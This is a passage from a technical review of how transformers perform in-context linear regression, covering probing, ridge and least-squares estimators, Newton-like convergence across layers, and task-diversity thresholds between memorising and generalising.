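A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained linear probes on a small transformer that predicts sequences from a process with three hidden states, where the correct output for any belief about those states is known exactly. A ridge probe decoded the belief with about 42 times the squared error of a probe fitted by ordinary least squares. But when they shifted the transformer's activations along each probe's directions and checked whether the output changed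 as it should, the error was about 110 times larger with the least-squares probe. In Meta's language model Llama-2-7B, shifting the activations along the least-squares probe's direction for a person's birth year worked no better than doing nothing.

The cause is a known weakness of least squares, which divides by the variance along each direction. A direction in which the activations hardly vary can therefore get a large weight from a tiny correlation with the target. A ridge penalty shrinks the weights on such directions.

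Akyürek and colleagues used mostly nonlinear probes, so this failure may not affect their results, but they ran no interventions. A direct test would replace the hidden states that encode one prompt's task vector with those from another prompt. If the model uses the encoded vector, its predictions for every new query should then follow the other prompt's rule. Until someone runs this test on a full softmax transformer, the probing results are consistent with the model performing explicit regression but don't establish that it does.

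### Replications from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments confirm the close match to least squares but also show its limits. Hill and colleagues repeated the GPT-2-style training with d = 20 and 40 examples. Even on prompts like those in training, the transformer's error levelled off orders of magnitude above that of least squares. This gap is less serious than it sounds, because with noiseless labels only rounding limits the accuracy of least squares, so any measurable error is many times larger. The gap Garg and colleagues found, 0.0006 against 0 for least squares, is of the same kind. Hill and colleagues' stronger argument against the least-squares interpretation comes from prompts unlike those in training.

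Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) measured this floor in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, training softmax transformers of up to 64 layers on noiseless problems with 20 examples and five coordinates. At first, each layer reduced the error more than a step of gradient descent does, a pattern that *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) links to faster iterative methods. But going from 32 to 64 layers made very little difference, and the deepest models stalled at a squared error of about 10⁻⁸, whereas gradient descent continues to roughly a millionth of that.

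This floor of 10⁻⁸ hardly matters for Bayes optimality, because least squares would have a far larger error, about 0.0036, on such prompts if the labels had noise of variance 0.01. It matters more for identifying the mechanism. If each layer ran another step of a convergent algorithm, the error should keep falling instead of levelling off. Liu and colleagues conclude that transformers are not learning standard numerical algorithms.

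This conclusion does not necessarily follow, because the floor could also come from imprecise training. Liu and colleagues found that architectures able to express gradient descent exactly still reached only about 10⁻⁵ under standard training, mainly because of the randomness of small training batches. A model could therefore run an approximate iterative method and still stop improving at this floor.

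In *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested Bayesian behaviour differently, by changing the prior. When they drew task vectors uniformly from a sphere, a prior with no preferred direction, the transformer closely tracked least squares and ridge regression at every prompt length. When the coefficients came from an exponential distribution, and so were never negative, the transformer beat both methods for prompts of up to about 30 examples. With coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric but has heavier tails than a Gaussian, the transformer had an advantage only below about 25 examples.

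A model that always ran ridge regression could not do this, whereas a Bayes predictor for the training prior would. But beating ridge regression does not prove that the transformer is optimal. Exponential coefficients with rate 1 have a mean of 1, and in short noiseless prompts a ridge predictor that shrinks towards this mean has half the error of one that shrinks towards zero. Some or all of the transformer's advantage could therefore come from learning the mean. Cao and colleagues suggest that the model infers the prior from the prompt, but training could instead have stored the prior in the weights.

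For nonlinear functions, *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (2026) similarly reports that the predictions of GPT-2-style softmax transformers move layer by layer toward those of exact kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear version of ridge regression.

The evidence that deep transformers match ridge regression across noise levels still comes mainly from Akyürek and colleagues' eight-dimensional models. They report which penalty fits best at each noise level, but that alone does not show how large the remaining error is. Later studies concentrate on noiseless labels or non-Gaussian distributions. Deep transformers are plausibly near-optimal in 20 or 50 dimensions with substantial Gaussian noise, but these experiments do not establish it.

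### How much of this is attention?

All the GPT-2-style models above contain feed-forward networks and layer normalisation, which rescales each token's hidden state to a fixed mean and variance, and they usually have many heads. The feed-forward networks and layer normalisation can both perform operations that regression needs, so the models' success is not evidence that softmax attention alone performs Bayes-optimal regression.

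Akyürek and colleagues' constructions rely on this. They multiply two numbers with GeLU, the nonlinear function in the feed-forward network, using the approximation

xy ≈ √(π/2) · [GeLU(x + y) − GeLU(x) − GeLU(y)],

which is accurate for small numbers. For x = y = 0.1 it gives 0.0099 instead of 0.01. They divide with layer normalisation, since rescaling a vector by its own standard deviation is a division. Least squares needs division to invert XᵀX, as *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) also points out in building a transformer for the one-variable case.

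Softmax attention is less suited to such arithmetic. Liu and colleagues prove that a single softmax head in one layer cannot exactly square its inputs, so it cannot exactly multiply. Even complete eight-layer transformers reduced the error only to 10⁻⁶ on a multiplication task, while two layers were enough to reach 10⁻⁸ on copying and linear maps.

The number of heads seems to matter less in deep models than in a single layer. In dimensions 1 to 20, Akyürek and colleagues found that one head per layer was enough for a transformer to match least squares more closely than it matched ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1. Later layers and feed-forward networks can presumably remove the label average that a single softmax head leaves in its output.

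The best evidence that attention is responsible for in-context regression comes from removing the transformer's other parts. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) trained more than 30 small softmax transformers on noiseless functions of the form ax + b. A model with 12 layers and 8 heads did as well without feed-forward networks as with them, and both versions had almost no error on prompts like those in training. Models with only feed-forward networks failed because information cannot pass between tokens without attention.

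So stacked softmax attention can be enough when there are only two coefficients to find and no noise. This is a much easier test than matching ridge regression on noisy labels in eight dimensions, because it requires inverting at most a 2 × 2 matrix and needs no shrinkage once two distinct points are available.

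## What depth adds when the input covariance varies

The single-layer theorems assume that every prompt has the same input covariance Σ, so the weights can store its inverse. If Σ changes from prompt to prompt, the model has to compute the inverse from the examples. Stacked layers can do this, and several papers give explicit constructions. It is less clear which method trained transformers use, and training on a single covariance does not require them to learn a general one.

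### Why one layer is not enough

Suppose half of all prompts have Σ = diag(1, 0.25), the other half have diag(0.25, 1), and the task vectors w have identity covariance. In the long-prompt limit, a layer with preconditioner A predicts with the coefficients AΣw. The best A is 1.05 times the identity. The predicted coefficient is then 105% of the true one for the high-variance input but only 26% for the other, and the layer's error is 11% of the error from always predicting zero. Longer prompts don't remove this error, because the layer applies the same A to both kinds of prompt.

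Barnfield, Sen and Sur prove a stronger statement in *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026). In their task each input combines two modalities, such as an image and its caption, and both are noisy measurements of one hidden number u. The label is ζu. Stacking the two modalities gives x = um + noise, where the vector m and the number ζ are new in each prompt. It follows that

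Σ = I + mmᵀ and w = ζm/(1 + |m|²),

so m determines both the input covariance and the direction of the task vector.

The covariance between label and inputs is Σw = ζm, which points in the same direction as w but is longer by a factor of 1 + |m|². A single linear attention layer cannot divide by this factor when it changes with the prompt, because in the long-prompt limit the layer's output is a polynomial in m and ζ with fixed coefficients, while the correct prediction has 1 + |m|² in its denominator. If |m| and ζ have continuous distributions, the layer's output equals the correct prediction with probability zero, whatever its weights. If |m| were the same in every prompt, the weights could store the factor and one layer would be enough, even if m pointed in a new direction each time.

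The argument extends to softmax because the tokens within each prompt are Gaussian. As shown earlier, softmax and linear heads then have the same long-prompt limit, and more heads, a residual connection or an affine readout only add terms of the same kind. The proof doesn't cover other token distributions.

The theorem rules out convergence even to the population regressor, the weakest kind of Bayes optimality, but it doesn't quantify the error, which can be small. If |m|² is 1 in half the prompts and 3 in the other half, with m in a random direction, the best common factor is 0.286, while the correct factors are 0.5 and 0.25. The avoidable error is then 18% of the error from always predicting zero in the first group and 2% in the second.

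### Ridge regression by repeated gradient steps

In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) construct attention-only transformers that approximate ridge regression to any accuracy. Every token stores the current estimate of the coefficients, each layer takes one gradient step on the ridge objective, and the last layer applies the final estimate to the query. The construction replaces softmax with ReLU, max(t, 0). Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, a pair of heads can reproduce the linear gradient exactly, and no layer needs more than three heads.

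The number of layers is

2κ ln(P/ε) + 1, rounded up,

where ε is the allowed error and P is the largest prediction that the construction has to handle. The condition number κ is

κ = (s_max + λ)/(s_min + λ),

where s_max and s_min bound the eigenvalues of XᵀX and λ is the ridge penalty. The learning rate must be small enough for the direction with the largest eigenvalue. Along the direction with the smallest, each step then removes only a fraction 1/κ of the remaining error, so the number of steps grows in proportion to κ.

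Even if Σ is the identity, the eigenvalues of XᵀX differ. With 20 dimensions and 40 examples, they typically range from about 3.4 to 117, a ratio of 34. Reaching an error of one thousandth of P would then take about 470 layers without a penalty. Noise reduces the number of layers needed. With σ² = 1 and a prior variance of 1/20, the correct penalty is 20, which lowers κ to 5.8 and the number of layers to about 80. The same weights must work for all prompts, so s_max and s_min must cover all of them. If every input has variance 1 in some prompts and 0.01 in others, κ is about 100 without a penalty, although each prompt by itself is well conditioned.

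For standard Gaussian inputs and a Gaussian prior, Bai and colleagues deduce that a transformer with a number of layers proportional to ln(1/ε) can bring the risk within ε of the Bayes risk. This holds for prompts of finite length L, provided that L is at least d/10 and at least of order ln(1/ε). The result comes much closer to establishing Bayes optimality than the long-prompt theorems do, but it shows only that suitable weights exist, and only for ReLU attention.

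The noise level can also vary between prompts, and then no single penalty is right for all of them. The proposed solution is to fit ridge regressions with several penalties on some of the examples, then choose the regression that best predicts the rest. In an experiment with noise of standard deviation 0.1 or 0.5, one trained transformer came close to the Bayes predictor at both levels after 20 examples and beat ridge regression with any fixed penalty. Transformers trained on only one level did worse on the other.

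Barnfield and colleagues use repeated steps differently, to correct the inputs before any regression takes place. In their cross-attention layers the queries come from evolving copies of the examples, while the keys and values come from the original inputs. Write Σ̂ for XᵀX/L, the covariance of the prompt's own inputs. With suitable weights, a linear version of such a layer changes the copy fᵢ of example i to

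fᵢ + η(xᵢ − Σ̂fᵢ).

This converges to fᵢ = Σ̂⁻¹xᵢ, and a final attention layer that averages yᵢ(fᵢ·x_q) then returns the least-squares prediction. Barnfield and colleagues prove, for linear attention only, that gradient flow on a restricted set of weights finds the Bayes-optimal solution for their task in the limit of many layers and long prompts.

### Newton's method needs far fewer steps

Newton's method, in the form relevant here, improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX by repeating

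M ← 2M − MSM,

and then predicts with the coefficients MXᵀy. Along a direction where S has eigenvalue s and M has eigenvalue m, the unrecovered fraction of the coefficient is 1 − ms. One iteration turns it into

1 − (2m − m²s)s = (1 − ms)².

Newton's method squares this fraction at every iteration, whereas gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − ηs at every step. If M starts as ηI, k Newton iterations give exactly the same result as 2ᵏ gradient steps.

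Take a matrix S with only two eigenvalues, 1 and 1/κ, and a learning rate of 1. The first gradient step recovers the whole coefficient along the stronger direction, so only the weaker one matters. To recover 99.9% of the coefficient there takes:

| κ | Gradient steps | Newton iterations from M = I | Newton iterations from M = S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 7 |
| 100 | 688 | 10 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 69,075 | 17 | 30 |

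The last column is there because Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of S in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023). They also show how attention can carry out an iteration. If each token stores both xⱼ and Mxⱼ, token t can score token j by xⱼ·(Mx_t), with Mxⱼ as the value. The sum over all tokens is then MSMx_t, the product the iteration needs.

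Their construction performs k iterations with k + 8 layers and a hidden size proportional to d. Like the construction by Bai and colleagues, it uses ReLU instead of softmax. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that linear attention alone can perform one Newton iteration for matrix inversion in two layers.

### Do trained transformers converge like Newton's method?

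Fu and colleagues trained the same 12-layer softmax transformer as Garg and colleagues, with 20 inputs and no noise. They then froze it and fitted a new linear readout to each layer to get that layer's predictions. For each layer, they searched for the number of Newton iterations, or gradient steps, that produced prediction errors with the highest cosine similarity to the layer's errors.

Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the transformer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. By the last few layers, the transformer had essentially converged to least squares. It also converged faster than conjugate gradient, which is faster than gradient descent but doesn't use full second-order information.

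This is strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but it doesn't show that the layers use Newton's method. BFGS, which builds up an approximate inverse differently, also matched the layers with a linear trend, and Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method. Their construction performs one iteration per layer, so it doesn't explain a rate of three per layer.

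In a footnote they cite a reply by Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024), who found that a variant of gradient descent can approximate the inverse implicitly and reach second-order rates. A stack can get this effect by updating the inputs as well as the labels. If a layer replaces every x by x − 0.3Σx, variances of 1 and 0.25 become 0.49 and 0.21, and their ratio falls from 4 to 2.3, which makes the problem easier for later gradient steps. One should therefore expect fast convergence from any stack that reuses its transformed inputs.

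In the test with unequal variances, half of the eigenvalues of Σ were 100 and half were 1, with new random directions in every prompt. The transformer matched 21 Newton iterations, about as many as with identity covariance, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. This comparison is less decisive than it seems, because it gives gradient descent one fixed learning rate. In a very long prompt, two steps with learning rates 0.01 and 1 would solve the task exactly, since each step removes the error for one of the two eigenvalues, whatever the eigenvectors' directions. With 40 examples, the eigenvalues of Σ̂ spread out and more steps are needed, but a stack with a different learning rate in each layer would be a much stronger baseline.

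A better test would vary the eigenvalues themselves. According to Barnfield and colleagues' summary, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved that the required depth then grows with the condition number, but they did not analyse training.

### Training on one covariance or on many

*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses what deep linear attention learns from different training distributions. In its main model, all layers share weights and update only the labels, so k layers take k gradient steps with the same preconditioner.

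When Σ is the same in every training prompt, depth helps only if prompts are short. With as many examples as dimensions (L = d), one layer has about half the error of always predicting zero, while a deep stack can remove nearly all of that error. As L/d grows, Σ̂ approaches Σ and the advantage of depth disappears, because a single step with the preconditioner Σ⁻¹ is then enough. Deeper models also learn this preconditioner.

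That shortcut fails on a new covariance. Suppose a model with k layers has learned Σ⁻¹ and receives long, noiseless prompts with input covariance Σ′ and task vectors with covariance Ω′. Its expected error is

tr Ω′ [(I − Σ⁻¹Σ′)ᵏ]ᵀ Σ′ (I − Σ⁻¹Σ′)ᵏ.

Each layer multiplies the remaining error in the estimate of w by I − Σ⁻¹Σ′. The Σ′ in the middle converts that error into prediction error on new queries, and the trace with Ω′ averages over tasks. If Σ′ = Σ, this factor is zero and so is the prediction error.

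Now suppose Σ and Σ′ have the same principal directions, and the variance along one of them changes by a factor r. The error along that direction, relative to always predicting zero, is (1 − r)²ᵏ:

| New variance / old variance | 1 layer | 2 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |

Additional layers correct the mismatch if the new variance is less than twice the old one. Above that, every step overshoots and more layers increase the error. Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula by rotating Σ, which raises the variance along some directions and lowers it along others. The error increased with the angle of rotation at every depth.

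If Σ is randomly rotated for each training prompt, the weights can't store an inverse that is useful across prompts. Training by gradient flow then keeps the preconditioner at a multiple of the identity, so the model learns plain gradient descent. This works for any covariance in the stable range, but it is slow. With variances 1 and 0.25, an infinitely long prompt and the best learning rate for each depth, the error with one layer is 11% of the error from always predicting zero. It falls to 4.8% with two layers and 0.7% with four.

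The theory turns this into a scaling law. Suppose the jth largest eigenvalue of Σ falls as j^(−ν), and the label variance beyond the first j directions falls as j^(−νβ). In k steps, gradient descent learns the directions with eigenvalues above roughly 1/k, about the first k^(1/ν), leaving an error of order k^(−β). When β = 1, doubling the number of layers halves this part of the error. Limited width, prompt length and training time each add a similar term. For a fixed amount of computation, the best depth grows as the width to the power ν.

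The power law is best read as a result about a restricted model. The main model assumes that the stack does not update its inputs, and a stack that did could converge like Newton's method. The law also relies on equal learning rates across layers. Bordelon and colleagues show that gradient flow keeps layers with separate weights equal if they start equal, but this equality is unstable. Replacing two equal learning rates by γ + δ and γ − δ lowers the long-prompt loss for small δ, so training from ordinary random weights would probably make the rates unequal. In the example with variances 1 and 0.25, two layers with learning rates 1 and 4 have no error, compared with 4.8% for two equal layers. For softmax attention, the paper reports that depth still helped in experiments but gives no proof.

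### Small models that compute the inverse by division

With one input there is no matrix to invert, only a variance to divide by. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, builds a two-layer linear-attention model with four-dimensional tokens that performs this division with layer normalisation. For an unknown slope and intercept, the least-squares prediction at the query u is

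ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where V is the variance of the prompt's inputs and C is their covariance with the labels.

The first layer subtracts the means from every token. The second computes V and C and forms a vector with two large entries, V and −V, and two tiny ones proportional to C(u − x̄). The standard deviation of these four entries is almost exactly V/√2, so normalising the vector divides the tiny entries by V, and the output weights scale them back up. Because the layer computes V from the prompt, the same weights work for any input variance.

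The evidence that training finds this solution is mixed. Hagiwara trained ten such models to reproduce the least-squares predictions, with a penalty that favours small output weights. If a model divides by V in this way, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second normalisation should be proportional to 1/V. The correlation between these two quantities exceeded 0.9 in only two runs. One of them had the lowest error, 0.000058, but a run with a correlation of 0.46 had an error nearly as low, 0.000090. Hagiwara's earlier version, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, also reported two runs above 0.9, but neither was its most accurate run.

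So a model can learn something close to the closed-form solution, but usually seems to learn another method. It can do the task without dividing, because the inputs always have variance 1 and V mostly stays between 0.6 and 1.4 in prompts of 50 examples. Over that range, a low-degree polynomial approximates 1/V well, and four steps of gradient descent reach an error of 0.000061. Training on prompts with widely different input variances would be a more informative test.

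### Depth and the shape of the prior

Raj and Reddy study inputs with identity covariance, so the model doesn't have to invert the covariance. They find a different use for depth when they limit how many numbers the model can take from the examples. A deep model can use earlier results to determine what it measures next, whereas a one-layer model's measurements must all be fixed in advance.

With a Gaussian prior, this flexibility doesn't help, because the posterior covariance depends on which directions the model measures, not on the values it finds. It is best to measure the directions with the largest prior variance, and one layer can do that. Trained deep and shallow linear-attention models with the same communication budget reached about the same error.

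Under the tree-structured prior, the observed values matter because they determine which coordinate to measure next. Each coordinate of w is a node in a binary tree, and w is nonzero only along one path from the root to a leaf. The sign at each node shows which branch the path takes. A tree with eight levels has 255 coordinates, but a model that follows the signs needs to measure only eight. A one-layer model can instead measure the sum over all nodes on a level, which contains the same sign but also noise from every direction in the sum. At the noise level in the experiments, theory predicts that this works for about 2.8 levels, compared with 5.6 for following the path.

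The trained deep model beat the best non-adaptive strategy that Raj and Reddy could compute, but did worse than the adaptive one. They then replaced the model's keys, from a chosen layer onwards, with keys from a prompt whose task had a different path. The error rose most when the paths separated near the root and the replacement began in an early layer, which would be expected if the model uses earlier results to choose later measurements.

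The advantage of depth depends on the communication limit. In Raj and Reddy's long-prompt setting, the averages of yᵢxᵢ contain all the information about w, so a single layer that could pass on all 255 of them, followed by a powerful enough feed-forward network, could compute the Bayes prediction. Raj and Reddy also report that depth helps ordinary softmax models on this task, but their detailed predictions and intervention concern linear attention.

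### The feed-forward network and a nonzero prior mean

Extra layers usually add feed-forward networks, which may account for some of the benefit. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024) isolate one such benefit in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*. Like Cui and colleagues, they give the task vectors a shared nonzero mean w₀, and the Bayes predictor shrinks its estimate towards w₀.

One layer of linear attention can't do this well. The label slot of the query token contains 0, so the query can affect the prediction only through its comparison with the examples, and the layer has no direct way to add w₀·x_q. Compared with a block that also has a linear feed-forward network, its lowest possible risk is higher by at least

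2w₀ᵀΣw₀/(3(L + 1)).

The feed-forward network supplies the missing path from the query's input to its label slot. The best such block computes

ŵ = w₀ + Γ · (1/L) Xᵀ(y − Xw₀),

which is one gradient step from w₀ with a preconditioner Γ that approaches Σ⁻¹ in long prompts. Its risk beyond the label noise is within a constant factor of the Bayes predictor's, provided that the variation between tasks contributes no more than a constant times the noise variance to the labels. Since Γ is fixed, the block still needs the same Σ in every prompt.

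Zhang and colleagues also trained six-layer GPT-2-style models with 20 inputs and 40 noiseless examples. When w₀ was 0, the loss was 0.003 with feed-forward networks and 0.024 without them. When every coordinate of w₀ was 10, the loss was 0.013 with them and 8.871 without.

The last number is large partly because the labels are much larger in that task. Always predicting zero would have a loss of 20 in the first case and 2,020 in the second. Relative to that baseline, the attention-only model's error rose from 0.12% to 0.44%. We would expect this from a model that treats w₀ as part of the unknown rule and estimates it again in every prompt. With feed-forward networks, the relative error fell from 0.015% to 0.0006%, which suggests that those models had stored w₀ in their weights.

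## Models trained on a limited number of regression tasks

A model's weights can store more about the training tasks than a shared prior mean. If training uses a finite list of task vectors, the model could store the whole list, and ridge regression is no longer the best predictor for the training prompts. Transformers trained on a long enough list still come close to ridge regression, which helps them on new tasks but leaves them worse than they could be on their training tasks. Researchers disagree about whether to call this behavior Bayesian.

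### Two Bayes predictors

Suppose an experimenter draws M task vectors w₁, …, w_M once from a standard Gaussian. Every training prompt then uses one of them, picked at random, with fresh inputs and noise. The Bayes predictor for these prompts is the discrete-prior estimator, which averages the listed tasks according to how well they fit the L examples:

ŵ = ∑ₘ wₘ exp(−Eₘ/2σ²) / ∑ₘ exp(−Eₘ/2σ²), with Eₘ = ∑ᵢ (yᵢ − wₘ·xᵢ)².

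The weights have the same exponential form as softmax attention weights, but the average is over stored tasks rather than prompt tokens. If the task is instead a new draw from the Gaussian, the Bayes predictor is ridge regression with penalty σ².

Suppose the list contains only the tasks (1, 0) and (0, 1), and σ² is 0.25. The prompt has one example with input (1, 0) and one with input (0, 1), and the noise happens to be zero in both. The longer prompt in the last row repeats each example ten times.

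| Task behind the prompt | Examples | Discrete-prior estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), on the list | 2 | (0.98, 0.02) | (0.80, 0.00) |
| (1, 0.5), new | 2 | (0.88, 0.12) | (0.80, 0.40) |
| (1, 0.5), new | 20 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.98, 0.49) |

The discrete-prior estimator is much more accurate than ridge regression on the listed task but less accurate on the new one. On the new task, more examples increase its error because they raise the posterior probability of (1, 0), but they bring the ridge regression estimate closer to the true coefficients.

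For any fixed prompt, the two estimates converge as M goes to infinity. When the list of tasks is finite, the discrete-prior estimator is always at least slightly more accurate on the listed tasks.

### The task-diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) compared trained transformers with both estimators. The inputs had eight dimensions and the noise had variance 0.25. Each prompt had 16 labelled pairs, so the last prediction could use 15 examples. The main model was a GPT-2-style softmax transformer with eight layers, two heads and 128-dimensional embeddings. They trained it on 128 million prompts, using up to 2²⁰ tasks (about a million).

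With up to about 64 training tasks, the model was as accurate as the discrete-prior estimator on those tasks and did poorly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, the model approached ridge regression much sooner than the discrete-prior estimator did. It was then far more accurate than that estimator on new tasks and somewhat less accurate on the training tasks.

A gradual shift like this could reflect too little training, so Raventós and colleagues increased the number of training prompts while keeping the list of tasks fixed. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, more training moved the predictions towards the discrete-prior estimator, as one would expect for a list of any size. Above the threshold, more training moved them closer to ridge regression, on both training tasks and new tasks. Larger batches and longer training gave the same threshold.

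With 2¹⁵ tasks, each task had appeared in about 3,900 training prompts, and knowing the list of tasks would still have improved predictions. Under the Gaussian prior, 15 examples carry on average about 22 bits of information about the task vector, and picking out one of 2¹⁵ tasks takes only 15 bits. A predictor that had memorised the list could therefore usually identify the task by the end of the prompt, while ridge regression would still have an error of about 0.3 beyond the label noise.

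Raventós and colleagues also tested tasks that lie between two training tasks. With 2⁵ training tasks, the model did no better at the midpoint than the discrete-prior estimator, and with 2¹⁵ it matched ridge regression. The threshold fell in the same range when the coefficients came from a Laplace distribution instead of a Gaussian.

Model size and regularisation both moved the threshold:

- A small model with four layers and 64-dimensional embeddings had its threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Making it deeper or wider raised the threshold, but widening the main model had no effect.
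- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold. It also left the models above the threshold further from ridge regression.

Larger models therefore needed more tasks before they stopped memorising, at least up to a certain size.

### How many tasks linear attention needs

Lu and colleagues derived the exact effect of task diversity on one layer of linear attention trained on a fixed set of n prompts. They let the dimension d go to infinity while holding L/d, M/d and n/d² constant. Learning becomes possible at these scales because a task vector has d coefficients to estimate and the layer's preconditioner has about d² entries. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations in about 100 dimensions agree with the results.

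Their measure of memorisation is the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. With long prompts, plenty of training data and no label noise, this gap is

1 − M/d

when M is below d, and zero when M is above d. Always predicting zero would have an error of 1. The reason is geometric: fewer than d tasks span only part of the space, and the layer learns nothing about the remaining directions. A new task has on average a fraction 1 − M/d of its squared length there. For shorter prompts the transition is smooth, and the gap eventually shrinks in proportion to d/M. The discrete-prior estimator would need a number of tasks exponential in d to close its own gap.

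Lu and colleagues present this transition as an explanation of the one that Raventós and colleagues found, but the two occur at very different numbers of tasks. A layer of linear attention multiplies the average of yᵢxᵢ by a fixed matrix, so it can't store a list of tasks. It can learn little more about them than their covariance, for which about d tasks are enough. The thresholds in the softmax transformers were roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, so they also grow in proportion to d, but at about 2,000 tasks per dimension instead of one. Much of the difference probably comes from the deep model's ability to memorise tasks.

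Lu and colleagues tested some of the predictions in softmax models with dimension d between 20 and 80. The theory predicts that the error peaks at about d² training prompts, where the layer can only just fit all of them. In the experiments, the number of prompts at the peak grew as d^1.66 for softmax attention alone, d^2.13 for two blocks with feed-forward networks, and d^2.08 for three. The peak depends on reusing a fixed set of prompts, so it is unlikely to appear when every prompt is new.

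In the two-block model, the gap between new and training tasks depended on M/d in the same way at every dimension tested, and it approached zero slightly before M reached d. These results support the predicted scaling and a transition in softmax models, but the exact error formulas apply only to linear attention. The two-block model had one head per block, small feed-forward networks and only 10d² training prompts, which may explain why it needed so few tasks.

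### How the estimator changes during training

A transformer can resemble ridge regression for part of its training and the discrete-prior estimator at the end. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) observed this in two-layer softmax transformers trained on prompts of 16 labelled pairs, with eight-dimensional inputs and a noise variance of 0.125. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* calls the effect "transient ridge" and credits Panwar and colleagues (2024) with first observing it.

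Models trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the discrete-prior estimator, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. Models trained on 182 or 256 tasks ended in between. Those with 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their error on new tasks fell and later rose. The error was lowest after about 2,600 of the 150,000 training steps with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128. Most of the change was in predictions made after two to four examples, where the two estimators differ strongly.

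This threshold is dozens of times lower than the one Raventós and colleagues found for their main model, although both groups trained on a similar number of prompts. The two groups identified the threshold differently, and their models differed in depth, width and learning-rate schedule. The number of tasks needed therefore depends on more than the regression problem.

Why would a model learn ridge regression first if the discrete-prior estimator has a lower training loss? Carroll and colleagues propose a trade-off between loss and complexity. They borrow it from a theory of Bayesian inference over a network's weights, in which the posterior after n samples favours the simpler solution until

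(ln n)/n < (difference in loss)/(difference in complexity).

If the complexities differ by 20 and the losses by 0.01, for example, the switch comes at about 20,000 samples. If the losses differ by only 0.001, it comes at about 250,000. A longer list delays the switch because it makes the discrete-prior estimator more complex and reduces its advantage in loss.

The measurements partly support this explanation. Carroll and colleagues estimated each model's complexity from how quickly its loss rises when its weights change slightly. For models that ended near the discrete-prior estimator, complexity rose with the number of tasks and passed that of the ridge-like models at about the point where transient ridge began. Complexity stopped rising above 32 tasks, which the theory does not predict. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these models may only partly approximate the discrete-prior estimator.

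A larger problem is that the formula eventually favours the discrete-prior estimator, however long the list is, but models above the threshold kept behaving like ridge regression. Limited capacity may be part of the reason, since smaller models had slightly lower thresholds. Too little training is a less convincing explanation, because with 362 tasks the error on new tasks was lowest after 28,300 steps, long before training ended.

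Raventós and colleagues found similar evidence in their small model. With up to 2¹⁰ tasks, the time at which the model came closest to ridge regression grew as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks should only about double the time. Above the threshold, however, the model kept getting closer to ridge regression until training ended, even after two million steps.

### Is a model above the threshold Bayesian?

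Raventós and colleagues call such a model non-Bayesian. The discrete-prior estimator is the Bayes predictor for the model's training distribution and would give the lowest training loss, but more training moves the model further from it. They conclude that Bayesian inference with the training tasks as the prior cannot explain how the model handles new tasks.

Raventós and colleagues tested a simple prior that is broader than the list of training tasks, with a Gaussian cloud around each task. They chose the width of the clouds to give the best results on new tasks. From 2¹³ training tasks onwards, the transformer still did better on new tasks than the estimator with this prior, so it isn't just using an imprecise copy of the list.

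Another version, which would give half of the prior probability to the list and half to the full Gaussian, fails for a different reason. At 2¹⁵ tasks, a typical prompt of 15 examples from a listed task would favour that task over the Gaussian by about 100 to 1. The predictor would therefore still identify listed tasks and do well on both training and new tasks, whereas the transformer makes ridge-like predictions on both.

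Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, give a more successful reply by placing the prior on whole predictors instead of on tasks. In their account, training gradually shifts probability between the discrete-prior estimator and ridge regression. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of the discrete-prior estimator are

η = γ N^(1−α) · (difference in loss) − (difference in complexity),

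and the transformer's prediction is an average of the two estimators' predictions, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the discrete-prior one. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compress the code and data that each predictor needs and raise the compressed size to a power β. A long list of tasks takes more space than the ridge formula, so ridge regression starts with an advantage.

They fitted only α, β and γ to the transformer's outputs at some of the checkpoints from 11 training runs, then used the formula to predict its outputs under other conditions. In linear regression, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the transformer's predictions on average. Transformers with wider feed-forward networks memorised more, and their fitted complexity penalty was correspondingly lower. This agrees with the effect of size in Raventós and colleagues' small models.

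On this view, a model above the threshold is Bayesian given a preference for simple predictors. Almost any behaviour is Bayes-optimal for some prior, so the label alone means little. The account has content because three fitted numbers predict the results of many training runs. But it departs from ordinary Bayesian inference in two ways:

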